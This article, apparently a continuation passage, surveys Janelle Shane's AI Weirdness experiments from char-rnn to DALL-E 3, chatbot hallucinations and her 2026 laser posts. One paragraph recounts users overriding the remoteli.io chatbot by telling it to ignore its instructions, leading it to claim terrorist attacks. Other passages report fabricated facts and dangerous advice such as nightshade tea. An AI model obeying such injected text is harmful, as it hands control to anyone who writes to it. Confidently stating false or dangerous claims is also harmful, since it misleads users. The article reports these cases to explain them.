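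The table lists the main tools in between. Shane also tried others, including a network that OpenAI had trained on millions of Amazon reviews, which she used to review her own book.

| From | Tool | Output | How Shane directed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | char-rnn | Text | Training from scratch on one dataset |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Text | Fine-tuning, or a list to continue |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Text | Prompts |
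| 2021 | CLIP with VQGAN | Pictures | Prompts |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Pictures | Prompts |
| By 2023 | ChatGPT, Bing and Bard | Text | Questions and requests |
| 2023 | DALL-E 3 | Pictures | Prompts |
| 2025 | char-rnn again | Text | Training from scratch |

### From training to prompting

GPT-2 had already learned to spell from a huge collection of internet text, so Shane could use much shorter lists than char-rnn needed, such as Science Friday's past topics.

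Shane's October drawing prompts show how her methods changed after that. She published the first set in September 2019 as ideas for a month of daily drawings, and later called the event Botober. By Botober 2022, she wrote, text generators had become "far too large to finetune" on a list. GPT-3's 175 billion internal numbers fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a laptop's memory can hold, so Shane had to prompt the models instead. The 2022 list of animals included Kiwifish, Clam Cat and Golden forearmadillo.

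In her 2020 post "Facts about whales", Shane wrote that when a network can imitate almost any text on the internet, the challenge is to tell it "precisely what to imitate". A line about whales might come from an encyclopedia, a children's quiz or an argument on a forum, so her prompt has to specify which one she wants.

GPT-3 could also process much more text at once, roughly 1,500 words, compared with 65 characters in the first recipe experiments. Shane used the extra memory for more complicated games, including personality quizzes, whose results have to fit their questions, and a meme from the first covid lockdowns in which people chose a house to quarantine in.

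### The secret squirrel

Some people had begun to argue that text generators must be sentient because they could describe being a sentient AI. Shane responded by asking GPT-3 to answer questions as if it were secretly a squirrel. It answered fluently and described a squirrel's fictional inner life. She told Scientific American in 2025 that describing the experience of being a squirrel "doesn't mean that it's actually a squirrel".

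If a model will describe being a squirrel as readily as being a sentient machine, its description alone is not evidence that it is either. The experiment does not settle whether a model could have experiences, and Shane did not say that it did.

In autumn 2022, the blog covered Twitter users' discovery that they could override the instructions of remoteli.io, a chatbot that promoted remote work, by telling it to ignore them. The model received both its instructions and the users' tweets as text, and it had no reliable way to determine which should take priority. One user told it to respond as if it were a squirrel and got the reply "None, as the advice giver is a squirrel." Others got it to claim responsibility for terrorist attacks. The trick was funny, but it also showed that a company could lose control of its chatbot to anyone who could write to it.

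### Pictures from words

Shane began working with pictures just as AI-generated text was becoming fluent, and they gave her new mistakes to write about. "The art of asking nicely", from the summer of 2021, used VQGAN and OpenAI's CLIP together. VQGAN converts a list of numbers into a picture. CLIP converts a picture and a caption into lists of numbers and scores how well the two match. VQGAN produces a picture, CLIP scores it against the prompt, and the software adjusts the numbers given to VQGAN to raise the score, repeating the process many times.

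Shane asked for "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" and then added words to improve the result. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary in *The art of asking nicely* (Willison, 2021), phrases such as "amazing awesome and epic" helped, but "ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper" helped most. CLIP had learned from pictures and captions on the internet, where those words, which describe a kind of web page rather than sheep, presumably tend to accompany sharp, bright landscapes.

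In 2022, AI Weirdness introduced DALL-E 2 as another model that uses CLIP. It was good enough that Shane had to look for its mistakes. She asked for well-known breakfast cereals on a supermarket shelf, and the results included a box with a literal honeycomb on it, a bowl of only raisins under the name "Rasn", and some colourful rocks called "Frfflys Stofls". The pictures were convincing, but the lettering was about as good as char-rnn's spelling early in training.

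Shane still found jokes in the lettering of DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. When she asked it for a Thanksgiving dinner with labels, it labelled the mashed potatoes "Grasted Potinos". In a later post, she asked for a cross-section of a fancy chocolate and got one with every layer mislabelled. She wrote in that post that so much AI output was now "derivative sludge" that she was enjoying the "pockets of weirdness" where she found them.

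### Why the old jokes became harder to get

Lawrence Evalyn had already named that change in April 2023, when he announced a "post-'weirdness' era" in a talk. The talk's subtitle begins with "ubi sunt", Latin for "where are they", the opening of many old laments. It continues with "LOVE 2000 HOGS YEA", in the style of the messages on the candy hearts that Americans exchange on Valentine's Day. Shane had trained char-rnn on 366 real heart messages in 2018. Evalyn showed char-rnn's results beside ChatGPT's and described commercial AIs as "confident bullshitters, not bumbling failures".

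The talk also proposed that context makes "LOVE FARTS" less funny than "STANK LOVE". The first apparently came from ChatGPT in response to a request for funny hearts, and the second from char-rnn. If so, the difference makes sense, because a rude word is an obvious answer to a request for a joke, while char-rnn was only supposed to copy sincere messages.

Memorisation also made larger models less funny. Even char-rnn could memorise a passage if it was famous enough to stand out in the data. When Shane trained it on the first lines of novels in 2017, it got stuck in the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, looping between "the season of Light" and "the season of Darkness". The loop was funny because the copying had gone wrong, but larger models can copy long passages correctly. Shane told Scientific American that a new AI pickup line would probably be a "depressing remix" of those already online,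 because the model would have memorised so many.

Shane similarly reported on AI Weirdness that AI-generated ideas for novelty socks weren't very novel "unless the AI is glitchy". A more capable model is better at predicting what people would normally write, so its sock designs are more ordinary and less funny.

Shane's solution in 2025 was to generate that year's Halloween costumes with a worse model, which she called a "tiny circa-2015" network and ran on a laptop. Her list was its only source of costumes, and it produced "Burderous bread cat", "Holy Cheesarenda", "Mid wonka" and "The Godfish". She titled the second of her two posts "Tiny neural net Halloween costumes are the best". That judgment was a matter of taste, though she had eight years of costumes to compare.

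### When the mistakes stopped looking like mistakes

From 2022, Shane wrote more about people who might rely on AI-generated text that contained errors. Errors in fluent text are harder to notice than obvious mistakes like a recipe that calls for chopped water.

Galactica was a language model for science that Meta released that November. When Shane asked it about a laser made entirely of cotton balls, it generated the claim that such a laser had achieved a maximum power of 1.39 watts. Cotton is a very unpromising laser material because it scatters light in all directions. But the answer looked like a measurement, with a unit and two decimal places, and a reader who knew nothing about lasers might have accepted it. In the title of her post, Shane called Galactica "the AI knowledge base that makes stuff up".

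Shane later tried the same thing with a subject she knew better than anyone, her own blog. G-Research's *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane (Talk and Q&A)* (2023) records a talk in Dallas that October in which she described asking Bing, Microsoft's chatbot, for the blog's greatest hits. Bing got some of the paint colours right but left one "chocolate" out of the recipe title "chocolate chocolate chicken cake". It also listed fake news headlines and slogans, neither of which she had ever generated. She then asked GPT-4, the model behind Bing, about the "Snowbonk" meme on Tumblr. Snowbonk was one of char-rnn's paint colours and had never been a meme, but GPT-4 gave a history of it involving a tiny walrus that people put in their refrigerators.

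### The spotless giraffe

In her best-known test of this kind, Shane gave two programs that describe images a photograph of a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. The last known case was in the 1970s, so the internet had almost no pictures of such a giraffe. According to the talk's transcript, the first program correctly identified the giraffe and the fence but did not mention the missing spots, and it added two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella. The second, Google's Bard, mentioned nonexistent spots several times, explained how they were distributed over the body, and described the giraffe as standing on its hind legs.

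Shane concluded that the programs gave the most probable description. That description would have been correct for nearly every other giraffe, so an ordinary photograph could not have revealed the problem. She argues that glitches matter because they show what a program does when the usual answer doesn't apply. Some disabled people told her they had been in the giraffe's position when dealing with automated systems.

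Plausible mistakes by AI can be dangerous. A plant-advice chatbot supplied a recipe for deadly nightshade tea. Shane said that its other answers looked fine to her, but that plant experts could see errors in those too. People had also begun to sell AI-generated guides to wild mushrooms, some of which recommended tasting mushrooms to identify them. Shane told Scientific American she had not predicted that such books would have a market, or that people would sell them without caring about the danger.

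### Should anyone use AI where the answer matters?

In the same interview, Shane said that a task is "not a good use for generative AI" if having the correct answer is important. She explained that models are trained to sound correct and be probable, and that nothing fundamentally ties their output to the truth. She thought AI was more useful for jobs such as transcribing voicemail, where a person who gets a garbled transcript can still listen to the original.

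By late 2026 the rule is too broad. AI models have proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and a proof must be correct to count. For many of these proofs, a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The result of this check does not depend on whether the model was optimizing for truth or plausibility. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that is much less work than finding the proof.

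Her explanation is also out of date in one respect. Training still starts with predicting likely text, but developers now also train models on math and programming problems that a computer can mark, rewarding them for right answers. This adds the link to correctness that she said was missing.

It does so only where a computer can check the answers, though. No program can confirm that a foraging guide has described a mushroom correctly, and the people who need the guide usually can't either. Current models still make errors in such subjects, and they state them as confidently as correct answers. A narrower version of Shane's rule therefore holds up well: where the answer matters, something other than the model has to check it. She comes close to this in the interview when she says that AI can write image captions if a person looks them over, and that the crucial step in AI-assisted drug discovery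 is to test the results in a laboratory.

Checking is harder when a model acts instead of just writing. In "When a chatbot runs your store", published after the 2025 costumes, Shane discussed chatbots that can search the internet, open documents, or edit and delete entire databases. A person can throw away a bad caption, but may not notice a deleted database until it is too late. The post is illustrated with a chart that shows net worth "trending definitely downward".

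### Lasers, sweets and stuffing

The newest entries on the blog as late as June 2026 were the store post and a set of April Fools' ideas, neither of which was about optics. The first dated post of the new run, the ranking of cartoon gemstones, is from 25 September, so the blog probably changed subject during that summer. An undated post, "Laser gems", may be slightly older. Shane had been collecting material for longer, and uploaded her photographs of laser-themed clothes in April and one of a laser-marked drink bottle in July.

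The blog published no posts about AI between 9 October and 13 November, according to the site's lists of recent posts, which cover every entry from that period. Not all of the posts are about optics either. *The Worm With 100 Butts* (Shane, 2026), posted on 23 October, presents a tiny hand-drawn booklet about a branching sea worm, which Shane thought of handing out to trick-or-treaters. She was still discussing AI in public that September, when the Physics World podcast on its weirdness came out on the 3rd. The blog's heading still describes it as "the strange side of machine learning".

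In these posts, Shane gives reasons for particular projects, such as her envy of astronomers' clothes, but she does not explain the absence of AI.

The gemstone post sorts the characters of *Steven Universe*, a cartoon about alien gems, by whether their minerals could make a laser. Shane puts jasper and malachite at the bottom because light cannot travel through them. Amethyst is clear, but nobody seems to have made it lase. A laser material has to store energy and then release it as identical copies of the light that hits it, a process called stimulated emission. Emerald can do this, and researchers built emerald lasers in the 1980s. Although pearl is cloudy, its regular layers can help to trap light, and a sheet of it soaked in fluorescent dye has produced weak yellow laser light.

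Shane next asked which Halloween sweet would make the best laser. She started by shining an ultraviolet torch on Jolly Ranchers, a brand of hard sweet. In her post of 16 October, she reported that the blue raspberry flavour turned from deep blue to hot pink, while the green one seemed to get dimmer. Grape went on glowing for about a second after she switched off the light. She suspected the food dyes, which fluoresce more strongly in thick or solid materials. Two weeks later, she tested sweets designed to glow, which had turmeric extract in their sprinkles, but some ordinary Jolly Ranchers were brighter. She then coated a Jolly Rancher in turmeric and found that it tasted terrible.

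In November she returned to *Steven Universe* to review its laser cannon, which the heroes drop, drag behind a van and fire on a sandy beach. They get it to work by hitting it and pleading with it, and Shane found this the most realistic part. Some lasers emit very short pulses only when many wavelengths share the space between the mirrors, and scientists start this on older models by jolting a mirror repeatedly. She wrote that scientists who do this for long enough come to believe it works better with a certain hand or catchphrase.

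A week later, Shane (2026) wrote in *Irn Bru. Made in Scotland with lasers* that the expiry date on a bottle of Scottish soft drink was smooth, frosted and colourless. A laser had probably heated the plastic just enough to remove some of the surface. The equipment is expensive, but it can mark curved, hot or wet surfaces better than an ink stamp.

Some readers had said that people probably shouldn't eat the glowing sweets. On 20 November Shane replied by putting Thanksgiving food under the same light, and nearly all of it glowed. Broccoli and Brussels sprouts were deep red because chlorophyll absorbs energy and gives some of it off as red light. A brown egg was bright red because of a chemical related to the haemoglobin in blood. Shane also ate the packet stuffing, which had glowed an unappetising bluish white.
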